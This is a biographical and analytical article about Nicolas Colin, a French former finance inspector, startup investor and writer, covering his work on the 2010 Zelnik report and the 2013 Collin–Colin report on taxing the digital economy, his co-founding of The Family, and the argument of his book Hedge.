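# Nicolas Colin: French civil servant, startup investor and writer on technology

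## Engineering, the finance inspectorate and a first book (to 2012)

Nicolas Colin is a French writer on technology and economics who has also been a senior civil servant, a startup founder and an investor. He co-wrote the French government's 2013 report on taxing the digital economy and, the same year, co-founded The Family, a firm that backed young European companies. His views on technology policy draw readers in finance and government partly because he worked in a ministry before making the startups' case to officials.

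### From engineering school to the IGF

Colin studied engineering in the 1990s and took a degree in computer science at Telecom Bretagne, an engineering school in Brittany. He never really practised because, as he told the investment podcast Hidden Forces in December 2025, he graduated right after the dotcom crash, when engineering had suddenly become unattractive. He went on to study public administration and American studies at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and then entered the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants until the state replaced it in 2022. In 2006 he joined the Inspection générale des finances (IGF). The degrees and dates come from speaker biographies, such as Les Rencontres Économiques' *Nicolas Colin*, that he seems to have written himself. The IGF post is better supported, since a government report of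 January 2010 lists him as an *inspecteur des finances*.

The IGF is the finance ministry's audit and advisory corps, and when Colin joined, it recruited largely from the top of each ENA class. Its inspectors work on assignment. A minister asks a question, and a small team interviews the people concerned, checks the figures and reports back with recommendations. The assignments extend well beyond taxes and budgets. In its account of 2025, the IGF listed spending reviews that fed into the budget, as well as studies of public transport funding, spending on laboratory tests and radiology, and advertising's role in sustainable consumption. In an earlier activity report, the service's leaders said their audience extended beyond the ministries they answer to and across the whole public sector.

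A post at the IGF carries influence because ministers commission and read its reports, and because inspectors often leave for senior jobs elsewhere. Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, has published the career history of one inspector who started at the IGF in 1988, moved to a minister's private office, chaired France Télécom's internet subsidiary Wanadoo and became deputy chief executive of the consulting group Capgemini. This is only one example, but the path is familiar in France.

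Colin used the term "Treasury official" in an interview on Hidden Forces, but it is a loose English translation of his position, since the French Treasury is a separate directorate of the same ministry. He said in the interview that most of his work in government consisted of writing reports and memos.

### The Zelnik task force

One of those reports brought him back to technology. In September 2009 the culture minister, Frédéric Mitterrand, set up a task force on culture online, according to The Next Web's *France considers taxing Google, MSN, Yahoo for online advertising revenue* (2010). Its members were Patrick Zelnik, head of the record label Naïve, Jacques Toubon, a former culture minister, and Guillaume Cerutti, who ran Sotheby's in France. Colin's biographies describe him as its "co-chief of staff", but his official title was rapporteur, which he shared with Constance Rivière of the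 Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Rapporteurs organise the inquiry and do much of the drafting. Only the three members signed the conclusions, so the proposals are not necessarily Colin's own opinions.

France had recently passed a law to cut off the internet access of people who downloaded music and films illegally. In *Création et Internet*, Zelnik, Toubon and Cerutti (2010) judged that policy necessary but far from sufficient. After more than a hundred interviews, they called on the state to make legal services cheaper. Their main proposal was a €50 music card that young people could buy for €20 or €25, with the state and the industry paying the rest. They rejected the "global licence", which would have given subscribers unlimited access to music for a few euros a month, because it would end creators' exclusive right to authorise copies.

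The task force did propose a tax on online advertising. Companies would declare the advertising revenue they earned from people using their services in France, and would pay a low rate on it. The task force expected the tax to eventually bring in about €10 million a year, mostly from Google, Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo! and Facebook. That was a small share of a plan costing about €50 million in 2010. The tax was based on where users were rather than where the company had its headquarters. This mattered because, according to an annex on the advertising market, French publishers complained that Google could undercut them thanks to the tax advantages of its European subsidiary in Ireland.

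The "Google tax" got most of the attention and a good deal of ridicule. Mark Mulligan of the research firm Forrester asked where such a tax would stop, since illegal downloading also needs computers and electricity. *French panel* (Doland, 2010) also quotes him as saying that the plan encouraged "laziness from the music industry". Zelnik had handed over the report on 6 January 2010, and President Sarkozy took up the idea the next day. By February the government was hedging. In the National Assembly, Dionis du Séjour told the economy minister, Christine Lagarde, that a tax on a search company was illegitimate and unworkable, and asked for an antitrust inquiry instead (*Régulation du marché de la publicité en ligne*). Lagarde referred the advertising market to the competition authority that same day. She said that her staff were still looking for a base for the tax, and that an imprecise one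 might hit publishers and cultural businesses. In May the culture ministry told another deputy, Salles (2010), that the legal questions were complex and still under study.

### Two years as an entrepreneur

Colin left the IGF in 2010 and ran a company called 1x1connect until 2012. He also co-founded a second business, called SAM Network in his Les Rencontres Économiques profile and Stand Alone Media in his platform.coop profile; the initials suggest they are the same company. Neither profile describes what the two businesses did, and Colin is the only source for the dates. On Hidden Forces, he mentioned one brief attempt at a startup and said he "failed miserably like many startup founders".

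When International Tax Review asked Colin in 2013 why the government had picked him to help write its tax report, he cited his post at the finance ministry, his time as an entrepreneur, and a book.

### *L'Âge de la multitude*

The book was *L'Âge de la multitude: Entreprendre et gouverner après la révolution numérique* ("The Age of the Multitude: Enterprise and Government after the Digital Revolution"). The publisher Armand Colin released it in 2012 and a revised edition with a new preface in 2015. Colin's co-author, Henri Verdier, knew the industry better than he did. According to Nonfiction's *Henri Verdier*, Verdier had studied science and sociology at the École normale supérieure, built an educational software business, and run a company that applied mathematical methods to the social web. He was also president of Cap Digital, a cluster of some 600 companies and 200 laboratories around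 Paris, and later became the French government's chief information officer. Colin told International Tax Review that he and Verdier wrote the book to educate the French elite about the digital economy.

They thought the elite needed it because the digital revolution had already happened. Ordinary people had made digital technology part of their lives, while the heads of companies and administrations went on managing as before. They believed these leaders had missed a new source of value. Dunod, the publisher of *L'âge de la multitude*, describes the multitude as the billions of individuals who now have an education, equipment and a connection, and whose lives, exchanges and creations drive growth.

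The economic argument starts from the textbook firm, and Marie-Christine Combes lays it out in a July 2016 review of the second edition, La Fonda's *L'âge de la multitude*. A firm combines capital and labour to make something. Economists write this as a production function,

Y = F(K, L),

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. Colin and Verdier looked at the large digital companies and found that neither input explained much. The companies employed few people for their size, and as a rule they held few fixed assets or patents. If the output is large and both inputs are small, something else must be contributing. Their answer was that the missing input lies outside the organisation and is intangible. In symbols, their claim amounts to a third term,

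Y = F(K, L, M),

where M stands for the activity of the multitude. A firm pays interest or dividends for K and wages for L. It pays no money for M, and does not own it either.

Firms have always benefited from things they do not pay for directly, such as schools and roads, which economists call externalities. Colin and Verdier added the exchanges among connected people to these. They argued that this input had become so large partly because the cost of technology kept falling, so individuals could own tools that once only organisations could afford. Intelligence and creativity had also multiplied outside companies, and innovation had become permanent, so that, in La Fonda's paraphrase, there were no more "technological cycles". That last claim seems at odds with Colin's later work, which depends on cycles.

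A map application makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a company gives drivers a free navigation app.

1. Each phone reports its position and speed while the app is running. When several hundred phones slow down on the same stretch of ring road, the company's software can infer a traffic jam, although no driver set out to report one.
2. The software sends other drivers round the jam. The app is now more useful than a printed map, so more people install it, and the additional phones make the next estimate more accurate.
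3. The company lets outside developers build on the map. A delivery firm or a restaurant guide adds its own data and brings its own customers, at its own expense.
4. The company sells advertising or charges the heaviest business users.

Engineers and servers are necessary at every step, but a rival with equally good engineers and no drivers would have a map that was out of date within the hour. The drivers get free directions in return, but their movements are still an input to production that the firm neither employs nor owns.

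The Zelnik report had described a similar loop two years earlier. Its annex on the advertising market included a draft referral to the competition authority, with an estimate that Google handled about 88% of French searches. The draft suggested that a leader with more information about users than its competitors could improve its search engine faster, and that they would find this hard to imitate. Colin was a rapporteur on that inquiry, so he had encountered the loop as a competition problem before he and Verdier wrote about it as a source of growth.

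Colin and Verdier argued that a company captures value created outside it by being open. In La Fonda's summary, the successful digital companies overcame the reflex to guard their know-how and protect their market, and opened as much as they could so that users and outside developers would bring their creativity to them. Colin and Verdier therefore ranked platforms above applications. An application does one job and is always becoming obsolete, whereas a platform stores what people contribute and lets others build with it, so it can outlast any particular product. In their account, the internet was the first platform and a common good on which all the others rest.

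Colin and Verdier advised companies to stop thinking of strategy as conquering markets and learn to prompt, collect and use what individuals create. Companies should let users take the lead, then give the resulting resources back to them through a platform. They gave the same advice to administrations and associations, and asked the state to adopt the same rule of openness. La Fonda gives public data as an example. From late 2014, France had a published strategy for the state's computing and was opening administrative data through a unit called Etalab. New companies could use the data to redesign services for citizens. Colin and Verdier also wanted politics to do more than copy the platforms. They warned that without a political revolution to complete the digital one, the result could be "a deeply unequal world".

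The argument describes a search engine or a social network well, but it fits an online retailer with warehouses and delivery vans less well. Even if customers' reviews and clicks improve its service, such a retailer looks much more like a traditional firm, with plenty of capital and labour.

The press received the book warmly, and Dunod quotes *L'Express* praising its clear teaching. Combes was more critical in her review for La Fonda, a think tank for the voluntary sector. She found the analysis resolutely optimistic and noted that the upheaval in privacy, human rights and economic life did not seem to frighten the authors. She asked whether the unequal world they warned of had not already arrived. She put the share of the world's population with internet access at only 42%, and thought it unrealistic to suppose that the general public had grasped the new order. She also saw regulation struggling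 to keep up.

Colin and Verdier partly answered this in the book by conceding that regulating the digital economy was a challenge for both economics and law. Their position on access also grows stronger with time, as Combes half admitted when she wrote that the 42% was constantly growing. But wider access doesn't address her other worry, that companies capture the creativity they set free. It may well make that problem worse, because each new user adds to the input that the platform collects without paying. Colin and Verdier also described markets as precarious and thought a firm does best to let the digital flow carry it. That is hard to reconcile with the Zelnik annex's description of Google, whose lead in data seemed to grow by itself. If the annex was right, openness can help a company become dominant, and the company may not need to stay open afterwards.

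## The Collin–Colin report on taxing the digital economy (2012–2013) and what followed

In July 2012 four French ministers asked Colin to study how the country should tax digital companies. They were Pierre Moscovici (economy and finance), Arnaud Montebourg (industry), Jérôme Cahuzac (budget) and Fleur Pellerin (small businesses and the digital economy). They paired him with Pierre Collin, a member of the Conseil d'État who specialised in company taxation. Colin told International Tax Review that Collin was one of France's best practitioners in the field. The pairing made sense because Colin knew the industry but was not a tax lawyer, and the Conseil d'État has the last word on when a foreign company owes French tax.

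The two worked from August to January and spoke to people in France, Silicon Valley and several American universities. Their list of interviews includes eight people from Google and one from Amazon, but nobody from Apple or Facebook. Also listed is Pascal Saint-Amans, who ran the tax centre of the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that maintains the model for most tax treaties. Oussama Ammar and Alice Zagury appear as founders of TheFamily, the firm that Colin co-founded with them that year, and the report's acknowledgements thank Ammar for his advice. The connection is relevant because one set of proposals was to simplify research tax relief for startups and reward large companies that invested in them.

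The government released the report on 18 January 2013 but did not endorse it.

### Free work

In *Task Force on Taxation of the Digital Economy*, Collin and Colin (2013) started from the idea that all the large digital companies watched their users closely. They called this "regular and systematic monitoring", a phrase from the draft of Europe's data protection regulation. The test is how intensely a company monitors its users. A service that records nearly everything a signed-in user does meets it, while a shop that takes an address at the checkout does not.

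Collin and Colin's main example was Netflix. When the company posted DVDs, it knew what customers ordered and how they rated it, but learned nothing while they watched. Once it streamed films, it could also see what people browsed, sampled and abandoned, and with more data it could make good recommendations using simpler calculations. Collin and Colin concluded that value had moved from the algorithm to the users' activity. This matters for tax because a company can assign its algorithm to a subsidiary in Bermuda but cannot move its French users there. Their evidence was a blog post by two Netflix employees, which is thin support for a general rule. The employees were explaining why their methods had changed, not where the company's profit came from.

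The data then go back into production, in the loop that Colin and Verdier had described in *L'Âge de la multitude*. Amazon, for example, used purchases to recommend products and forecast demand, and Facebook served a billion users with barely more than 3,000 staff. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase had described how firms choose between hiring employees and buying from suppliers. Collin and Colin added a third option, in which a firm offers an application that people like using, records what they do with it, and uses the results in the business without paying them. They called this unpaid contribution, which the book had also described, *free work* ("free labour" in the official English translation) and based a tax claim on it.

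The argument is that users do this work in a particular country, and that the country's spending on schools, social insurance and broadband makes their activity possible, so companies that profit from it should help to pay. But public spending alone is not enough to justify the tax. A German carmaker's French customers also drive on French roads, and under the usual rules that gives France no right to tax the carmaker's profits. The argument therefore also requires that a search engine's users be producers as well as customers. Anyone who thinks they are only customers, who provide data instead of money, has little reason to accept it.

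Collin and Colin cited an estimate that Google, Apple's iTunes, Amazon and Facebook together had revenue of €2.5 billion to €3 billion a year in France. The companies paid an average of €4 million in French corporate income tax, when they would have owed around €500 million under French rules. The €500 million figure looks high. At the French rate of about a third, it would mean profits of €1.5 billion, or at least half of revenue, and the report describes Amazon as a low-margin business. But even a much smaller bill would have been many times what the companies paid.

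### Why France could not tax the profit

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there. That is either a fixed place of business, such as an office or factory, or a dependent agent who signs contracts on the company's behalf. In 2003 the OECD accepted that a server could count as a fixed place of business, but it ruled out software and data because they are not physical. A service that runs in the cloud therefore falls outside the definition, however many people use it. Facebook, for example, had 8 million users in France before it opened an office there.

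French domestic law went further than the treaties. In 1968 the Conseil d'État ruled on a Monaco company that sold radio advertising to French clients and broadcast it to French listeners. The court held that the company was doing business in France, although it had no premises there, because it completed a full business cycle in the country. Collin and Colin thought the same principle might apply to a company that collects data from French users to target advertising at them. But treaties override domestic law, and France had treaties with Ireland and Luxembourg, where many such companies had their European bases.

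### The main proposal

Collin and Colin wanted a new kind of permanent establishment for the digital economy. A company would have one in any country where it provided a service using data from the regular and systematic monitoring of users there. Colin put the condition slightly differently in a VentureBeat article a few days after the report was published, writing that the data had to come from a domestic market and be used in a business aimed at that market.

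France could not make this change alone. Collin and Colin wanted the OECD to write the definition into its model treaty, after which France would renegotiate its own treaties, above all with Ireland and Luxembourg. They also suggested a single multilateral convention or a European directive. They were somewhat encouraged that EU members had already agreed unanimously to charge value added tax on digital services in the customer's country from 2015.

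A new definition would achieve little by itself, because even if France could tax a company's French business, that business could pay a large royalty to a foreign affiliate for software and report almost no profit. The second half of the reform would let tax inspectors treat the ability to attract users and collect their data as equivalent to an asset of the French establishment, and disallow the part of the royalty that really paid for the users' contribution.

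To see why both halves are necessary, suppose an Irish company runs a search engine and sells €100 million of advertising aimed at French users.

- It pays €11 million to a French subsidiary for sales support, which costs the subsidiary €10 million to provide. The subsidiary makes €1 million.
- It spends €49 million on other costs, which leaves €40 million.
- It pays €38 million of that to an affiliate in a tax haven as a royalty for the search software, and declares the last €2 million in Ireland.

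Suppose also that the French tax rate is 30% and that, after the full reform, the two sides agree that half the royalty reflects the French users' activity.

| € million | Before the reform | New permanent establishment only | Full reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's profit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other profit that France can tax | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Total that France can tax | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| French tax | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.6 |

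Nearly all the gain comes from the royalty. The new permanent establishment gives France the right to argue about it.

### The interim tax on data collection

International talks would take years, so Collin and Colin proposed that France introduce its own tax in the meantime. It would apply to French and foreign companies that monitored large numbers of users in France. They left the minimum number of users "to be determined", but wanted it high enough to spare startups and limit the tax to a few companies at first. The threshold would treat identified and anonymous users separately.

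A company would pay a fixed charge for each user it monitored, and the charge would fall as it gave users more control. A company would do well if it

- told users clearly what it collected and asked for consent in terms they could understand;
- made it easy for them to see and correct their data;
- let them take the data to a competitor, much as people keep a phone number when they change operator;
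- let other companies' applications use the data at the user's request.

The best performers might pay nothing. Each company would declare how much data it collected and hire an outside auditor to assess its practices. *French report recommends privacy tax*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that a company would move into a higher bracket if it claimed the right to exploit users' data for other purposes and made the data hard to recover. Neither good marks nor paying the tax would exempt a company from data protection law.

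Collin and Colin compared their proposed tax on data to a carbon tax, and spoke of a "predator pays" principle to match "polluter pays". The comparison also had a legal purpose. The French constitution requires taxes to reflect people's ability to pay, and a company's profits do not rise in step with the data it collects, so a plain tax on data would probably have been struck down. But the Constitutional Council allows a different basis when a tax is meant to change behaviour and its design fits that aim. They therefore insisted that raising money was not the main purpose.

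The comparison with a carbon tax is weaker in practice. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and inspectors can estimate emissions from the fuel a company burns. Control over personal data has no such unit, so auditors would have had to score companies using a chart that did not yet exist. Collin and Colin also wanted the tax both to improve companies' data practices and to serve as "bargaining capital" for the OECD talks, but these aims conflicted. A company that improved its practices would escape the tax and still pay almost no French tax on its profits, leaving France with little to bargain with apart from what its tax inspectors had learned about the company's business.

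### Objections

Collin and Colin admitted that none of the economists they consulted could offer a formula for the share of a company's value that came from data gathered by monitoring users. They argued that taxing multinationals is largely a matter of negotiation anyway, and that inspectors already judge the prices affiliates charge each other by looking at similar deals. The digital economy also produces plenty of usable evidence, such as audience figures and the price of a click. They had also found a working rule in New York, where tax officials advised in 2009 that a website should allocate its advertising revenue by the share of its subscribers who lived in the state.

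This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the New York rule divides revenue between places without separating the users' contribution from the software's. The split between users and software determines how much France collects. In the example above, French tax would drop from €6.6 million to about €2 million if the users' share of the royalty were a tenth instead of a half. The authors themselves said the outcome would depend on a balance of power between companies and tax authorities.

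Some critics disliked the idea of users as workers. The Next Web's *Should Google and Facebook be taxed for collecting your personal data?* (2013) warned that classifying them as unpaid employees would raise countless other problems, and that a tax might threaten services that people get in exchange for their data. Collin and Colin had rejected the employee comparison in the report. They noted that if users were employees, France might have to tax them on the free services they received in return. They wanted only to count what users contribute when countries divide up a company's profit.

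Others doubted that the interim tax could work. De Filippi (2013), in *Taxing the cloud*, pointed out that it might also apply to online banks and shops, and quoted Senator Bruno Retailleau, who found the report "intellectually outstanding" but its practical implementation "very delicate". Collin and Colin's answer was to start small, perhaps with app stores alone. Enforcement was harder, because if a foreign company refused to declare its data, their last resort was to have French internet providers inspect the traffic leaving the country. They conceded that people might see this as government intrusion, even though the tax was meant to protect privacy.

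The most consequential criticism came from the French Digital Council, an advisory body that the ministers asked to consult on the proposals. Its *Consultation on taxation of the digital economy* (2013) praised the work on data and value as an excellent starting point for international talks, but advised against the interim tax unless several countries adopted it together. The council thought a French tax would weaken the country's position in the negotiations and fall hardest on the companies least able to avoid it, many of them French. The disagreement was about tactics, since Collin and Colin expected a national tax to strengthen France's position.

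Colin told International Tax Review that digital business leaders generally praised the report's account of how they created value but rejected any special tax regime for their companies. He had predicted in VentureBeat that reform would be "a relief" to them because they could stop dealing with angry politicians and journalists.

### What happened to the idea

France never introduced the data tax. The report's documented influence is mostly on the French debate of 2013, where it led to the Digital Council's consultation. Colin also described "informal but frequent and in-depth" contacts with the OECD before it adopted its action plan against tax avoidance that year. The interview with Saint-Amans makes his account plausible but does not show that the OECD took its ideas from the report. The G20 had raised the problem in June 2012, a month before Colin's appointment, and a new definition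 of permanent establishment was already on the OECD's agenda by the time he and Collin finished.

In 2015 the OECD published its conclusions on the digital economy. It had examined a test based on "significant economic presence", which could take account of users as well as sales, but did not recommend it.

The European Commission came closer to the report's design in March 2018, when it made two proposals. The permanent one would have let a member state tax a digital company's profits if the company had more than €7 million in revenue, 100,000 users or 3,000 business contracts there. The interim one was a *digital services tax* of 3% on large companies' revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. The combination of a new permanent establishment and a stopgap tax closely resembles what Collin and Colin had proposed, as does the reasoning about users who create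 value. But the resemblance doesn't show that the Commission drew on their report, since these ideas were common in tax policy by 2018. Neither proposal became law, because EU tax measures need unanimous support and Ireland and some of the Nordic countries objected.

France acted alone in July 2019, adopting a 3% digital services tax on revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces. The tax applies to groups with digital revenue above €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Like the 2013 proposals, it uses the location of users to decide what France can tax, but otherwise it works differently. The search company in the example would owe €3 million on its €100 million of revenue even if it made a loss, whereas under the report's main reform a company with no profit would pay nothing. The French tax also does not fall when a company treats its users' data better.

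Collin and Colin had warned against taxes of this kind. They objected that earlier proposals covered only a few business models, and that powerful companies could pass the cost on to others. Amazon did this in 2019, when it announced a 3% increase in the fees it charged French sellers. The closest precedent for the 2019 tax in Colin's career is the levy on advertising revenue that the Zelnik task force proposed in 2010.

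The OECD talks eventually produced an agreement in October 2021, when more than 130 countries backed a plan to reallocate part of the profits of the very largest multinationals to the countries where their customers and users are, even if the companies had no physical presence there. This met the main aim of the 2013 report, but using a different method. The plan covers most industries and reallocates a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue, so nobody has to work out what users' free work is worth. Governments also promised to withdraw their digital services taxes once the plan took effect, which suggests that Collin and Colin were right to think a national tax could be useful in a negotiation.

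But the plan has not taken effect. It depends on a convention that cannot enter into force without the United States, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force there. France kept its tax, and the Digital Council's warning about acting alone now looks sounder than it did in 2021. Euronews' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026) reports that on 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped the tax. President Emmanuel Macron refused the same day. Sun's *马克龙：不会屈从美方威胁而取消数字税* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Macron said the United States had no right to make laws for Europeans and that he hoped to settle the matter by negotiation. Eleven days later Trump extended the threat to the rest of Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump threatens 100% tariffs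 over EU digital tax* (2026).

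## The Family and the book Hedge (2013–2021)

The Family opened in Paris in January 2013, the same month the government released the tax report. Colin founded it with Alice Zagury, who had been a project manager at France's first startup accelerator, and Oussama Ammar, a serial entrepreneur who had worked in Silicon Valley. In *The Family feud*, O'Brien (2022) recalls how influential and polarising the firm was in its early years. He was writing for Sifted, a news site about European startups, which disclosed that Colin was one of its paid columnists.

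### What startups got and what they gave

Founders who joined The Family got advice, events, contact with other founders and a course called Koudetat that explained how to build a startup. The firm took a 3% stake in some of their companies and also sold tickets to its events and courses. Over time it focused more on helping founders raise money. By March 2019, when Jestin (2019) interviewed Colin in Singapore, The Family kept a list of venture capital firms it trusted and tried to get founders good terms quickly.

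The Family ran a community without fixed intakes, and its founders insisted that it was not an incubator. A typical accelerator admits a group of companies for a few months, assigns them mentors and often houses them together. Colin told Jestin that he did not believe in putting startups under one roof, as the Paris campus Station F does, or in mentors for European startups. He also said the firm wanted to become a new Berkshire Hathaway, the Warren Buffett holding company that keeps many of its investments for decades.

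A 3% stake takes a long time to pay for that much help. Suppose a startup gives The Family 3% and then raises money three times, each time issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged company. The Family's stake shrinks to about 1.5%. If someone buys the startup for €100 million several years later, The Family receives about €1.5 million. A few very large successes have to cover the cost of helping the other startups, and The Family needs other income in the meantime.

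After two years the partners decided that France was too small. Colin explained in his 2018 book *Hedge* that investing in young companies had become a global market, and that The Family could not keep attracting the most ambitious founders with a portfolio from one country. The firm opened in London and Berlin. He acknowledged that language, regulation and above all culture still kept European startups from treating the continent as their home market.

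Estimates of the firm's size vary with what is counted. The author's note in *Hedge* gives a portfolio of more than 150 startups in 2018. In a 2022 email to investors, Colin said The Family itself held shares in more than 120; some of the others had presumably closed or been sold. French Tech Journal's *The Family* counted almost 200 in 2023 by including indirect investments made through special purpose vehicles, companies that each pool many people's money to buy shares in a particular startup. O'Brien (2023), in *The Family Files*, counted 74 of these vehicles, which had raised €25.4 million since 2014. The Family valued them at €81 million and was entitled to a share of their profits.

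The portfolio included PayFit, which makes payroll software, and the search company Algolia, both of which reached valuations above $1 billion. But the firm lost about €20 million between 2014 and 2018, according to a group of its shareholders. With a 1.5% stake in each company, it would need companies to sell for a total of about €1.3 billion to recover that much.

*Le chemin de croix des investisseurs de The Family. Partie 1* (Pichard and Henni, 2026) reports that some 250 backers invested €23 million in the firm and that only one has received any money so far. That backer is LGT, the investment firm of Liechtenstein's princely family, which invested €10 million in 2018 on condition that it be paid before the others until it had doubled its money. It has received €7.6 million, so the next €12.4 million paid out will also go to LGT.

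### Colin's part

Colin was the partner who dealt with governments and large companies. He thought this work mattered more in Europe than in the United States, because European founders had less capital and could not risk making enemies in government, universities, the press and established business. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, and the British chancellor George Osborne both visited the Paris office near the Place de la Bastille.

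By 2018 he had also served on the board of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and sat on the board of Radio France, the national public broadcaster. He taught corporate strategy and public policy at Sciences Po, where he had studied. Despite his time at the CNIL, he thought Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, didn't work, and he explained why in Singapore.

His advocacy led to a criminal defamation case. The French government had decided that any car without a taxi licence must wait 15 minutes between booking and pickup, a rule aimed at Uber and similar services. Colin watched an interview with Nicolas Rousselet, whose family group dominates the Paris taxi trade, and wrote a blog post calling Rousselet's view of innovation derisory and mistaken. The newspaper *La Tribune* republished it. Rousselet sued, and in February 2014 a police officer summoned Colin by letter to appear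 before an examining magistrate. Under French law, a private complaint of this kind is enough to bring an indictment without a prosecutor's decision.

Colin says that the court cleared him and that the 15-minute rule was never enforced and did not last. He also admits that the case helped The Family's business by attracting founders who were trying to enter regulated industries. He says he had no particular interest in taxis when he wrote the post, but The Family did back Heetch, a French ride-hailing app, so it had a financial stake in the wider argument.

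### The argument of *Hedge*

The Family published Colin's first book in English, *Hedge: A Greater Safety Net for the Entrepreneurial Age*, which opens with the taxi case. He had begun to think that the hostility he met in France was spreading to the United States, and he wanted to know why people who had welcomed the internet in the 1990s now feared it.

He traced much of the change to the 2008 financial crisis, which came just after the iPhone. Airbnb grew because people were struggling to pay their rent, and Uber could recruit drivers because so many people had no better job. The new companies therefore arrived as people's lives were becoming less secure. Colin thought people had reason to worry, and that the technology industry would not prosper until it helped make their lives secure again.

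He drew on Carlota Perez, an economist who holds that each technological revolution needs new institutions before most people benefit from it. His main comparison was with the arrival of mass production. In the 1920s, output per worker in American manufacturing rose by 43% while wages barely moved. Factory work was frightening and insecure. The secure factory jobs that people now miss came only after governments, unions and companies had built what Colin calls the Great Safety Net.

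That net protected households against losing their income through unemployment, illness or old age, and much of it depended on having a steady job. In the United States, benefits became tied to jobs partly by accident. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped companies from competing for scarce workers on pay, so they offered health insurance and pensions, which were tax-deductible. Employers also benefited from the net because mass production depends on customers with secure incomes. Colin calls the arrangement "a sort of providential gift" to the executives of the day, many of whom had opposed it.

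He was interested in how the deal came about. Roosevelt first tried to raise prices by restricting supply, but the Supreme Court struck down the scheme. His second attempt succeeded because industries with heavy investments and their bankers sided with labour. They accepted worker-friendly laws, and in exchange the government and the unions supported free trade, which gave those industries larger markets. Colin believed Silicon Valley and the Democrats had nearly made a similar bargain under Barack Obama, and he wanted the large American technology companies to try again.

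The old safety net fits the new economy badly because fewer people work in the way it was designed for. Colin divides workers into *settlers*, who stay in one place and want a stable routine, and *hunters*, who move between jobs and cities looking for the next opportunity. The postwar institutions served settlers. He expected many more people to live as hunters, whether they liked it or not, and the last part of the book covers what they would need in training, occupational licensing, housing, transport, consumer finance, insurance, tax and collective bargaining.

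### One worker's finances

Suppose a freelance video editor in Paris earns €40,000 in a good year and €4,000 the next, after losing two clients. Her neighbour has a permanent contract and earns €22,000 in both years. Over the two years they earn the same amount, but nearly every institution treats the neighbour better.

Tax is the easiest part to calculate. Under a simple system that takes nothing from the first €10,000 of a year's income and 30% of the rest, the neighbour pays €3,600 each year, or €7,200 over two years. The editor pays €9,000 in the good year and nothing in the bad one. That is €1,800 more on the same total income, because she can't use most of her second tax-free allowance. Colin's section on tax is headed "We should all be taxed like Donald Trump". Trump had reported a loss of $916 million in 1995, which he could set against his income in other years. If ordinary people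 could also spread income across years, the editor would pay the same €7,200 as her neighbour.

Her other problems come from having no payslip. Landlords and banks prefer her neighbour, who can show a permanent contract, although the editor may have better prospects over ten years. Colin wanted new kinds of lenders for people like her, who could then borrow in a bad year and repay in the next good one. He also wanted affordable housing, both for people who have to move to find work and for those who stay put. She would also need insurance that stayed with her from client to client and covered a sudden fall in earnings, since unemployment insurance usually pays out only when an employee loses a job.

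If video editing work disappears, the editor has to find another kind of work quickly. Colin doubted that more years of formal education would solve this problem, and favoured lifelong training and licensing rules that made it easier to enter a trade. He also proposed "exit unions", which would help members leave for something better, unlike traditional unions, which bargain with an employer for people who mean to stay. An exit union might help the editor when she has a bad client and several possible replacements, but it would help her much less in the year when there are none.

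Businesses would also benefit, because a company could hire for a short project without leaving someone uninsured afterwards, and more people could risk starting a firm. Colin thought Obama's health reform had already helped in this way by separating health cover from stable employment. He saw an opportunity for Europe because its public health care, child care and education were still strong and entrepreneurs could build on them.

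### Who would build it, and whether basic income would do

Hathaway reviewed the book enthusiastically in November 2018, in a piece also called *Hedge*. He praised the research, which has 527 references, and quoted Colin's closing argument that entrepreneurs should build the new safety net piece by piece. Colin accepted that governments had a role, but thought Western ones were too stuck in bureaucracy and party conflict to discover what would work. The examples he gave in Singapore included Side, a company in The Family's own portfolio, and Lambda School, an American programming school that charged students a share of their later salary instead of upfront fees.

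This is the weakest part of the book. Hathaway reads it as a plea for entrepreneurs to take on social problems instead of more lucrative short-term work, but if that work pays better, investors will probably keep funding it. Several items on Colin's list also need legislation. A startup that helps the editor fill in her tax return cannot let her average her income over two years. Insurance is also difficult because people who expect a bad year are the keenest to buy protection against one, which pushes up the price and drives away everyone else. Postwar governments dealt with this by making people join. Colin's own history of the New Deal, with its laws and hard bargaining between industry and labour, seems a better guide to what would be needed than his conclusion.

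Lambda School turned out to be an unfortunate example. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau permanently banned the company, by then called BloomTech, from consumer lending after finding that it had deceived students about the cost of its loans and exaggerated how many graduates found jobs. One bad company does not refute the case for private providers, but it suggests that people with little security need protection when they buy it from them.

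A universal basic income would be much simpler. The state would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they had a job, and it wouldn't need a new lender or a new kind of union. If the editor received €500 a month, her income in the bad year would rise from €4,000 to €10,000, before any tax changes to pay for the scheme. Unlike the old safety net, the payment would follow her from client to client.

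Colin called basic income the solution of "the politically inexperienced Silicon Valley engineer" and titled his conclusion "Basic Income Isn't Enough". He saw both basic income and proposals to slow technology down as responses from people who believe jobs are bound to disappear. Wages had also lagged behind output in the 1920s and later recovered, so he thought it was better to build institutions that would make the new jobs good ones.

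That answers people who want a basic income because they expect work to end, but not those who want it because work has become irregular, which is Colin's own diagnosis. His stronger point is in the title of the conclusion. Even with €10,000, the editor can't easily rent a flat in Paris, and a basic income gives the same amount to someone who has just lost most of her income as to someone who has lost nothing. Insurance can direct more money to the person who needs it. But a country could have both, and a guaranteed €500 a month might well make the editor a safer customer for the lenders Colin wanted to see.

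### The end of new investment and the dispute with Ammar

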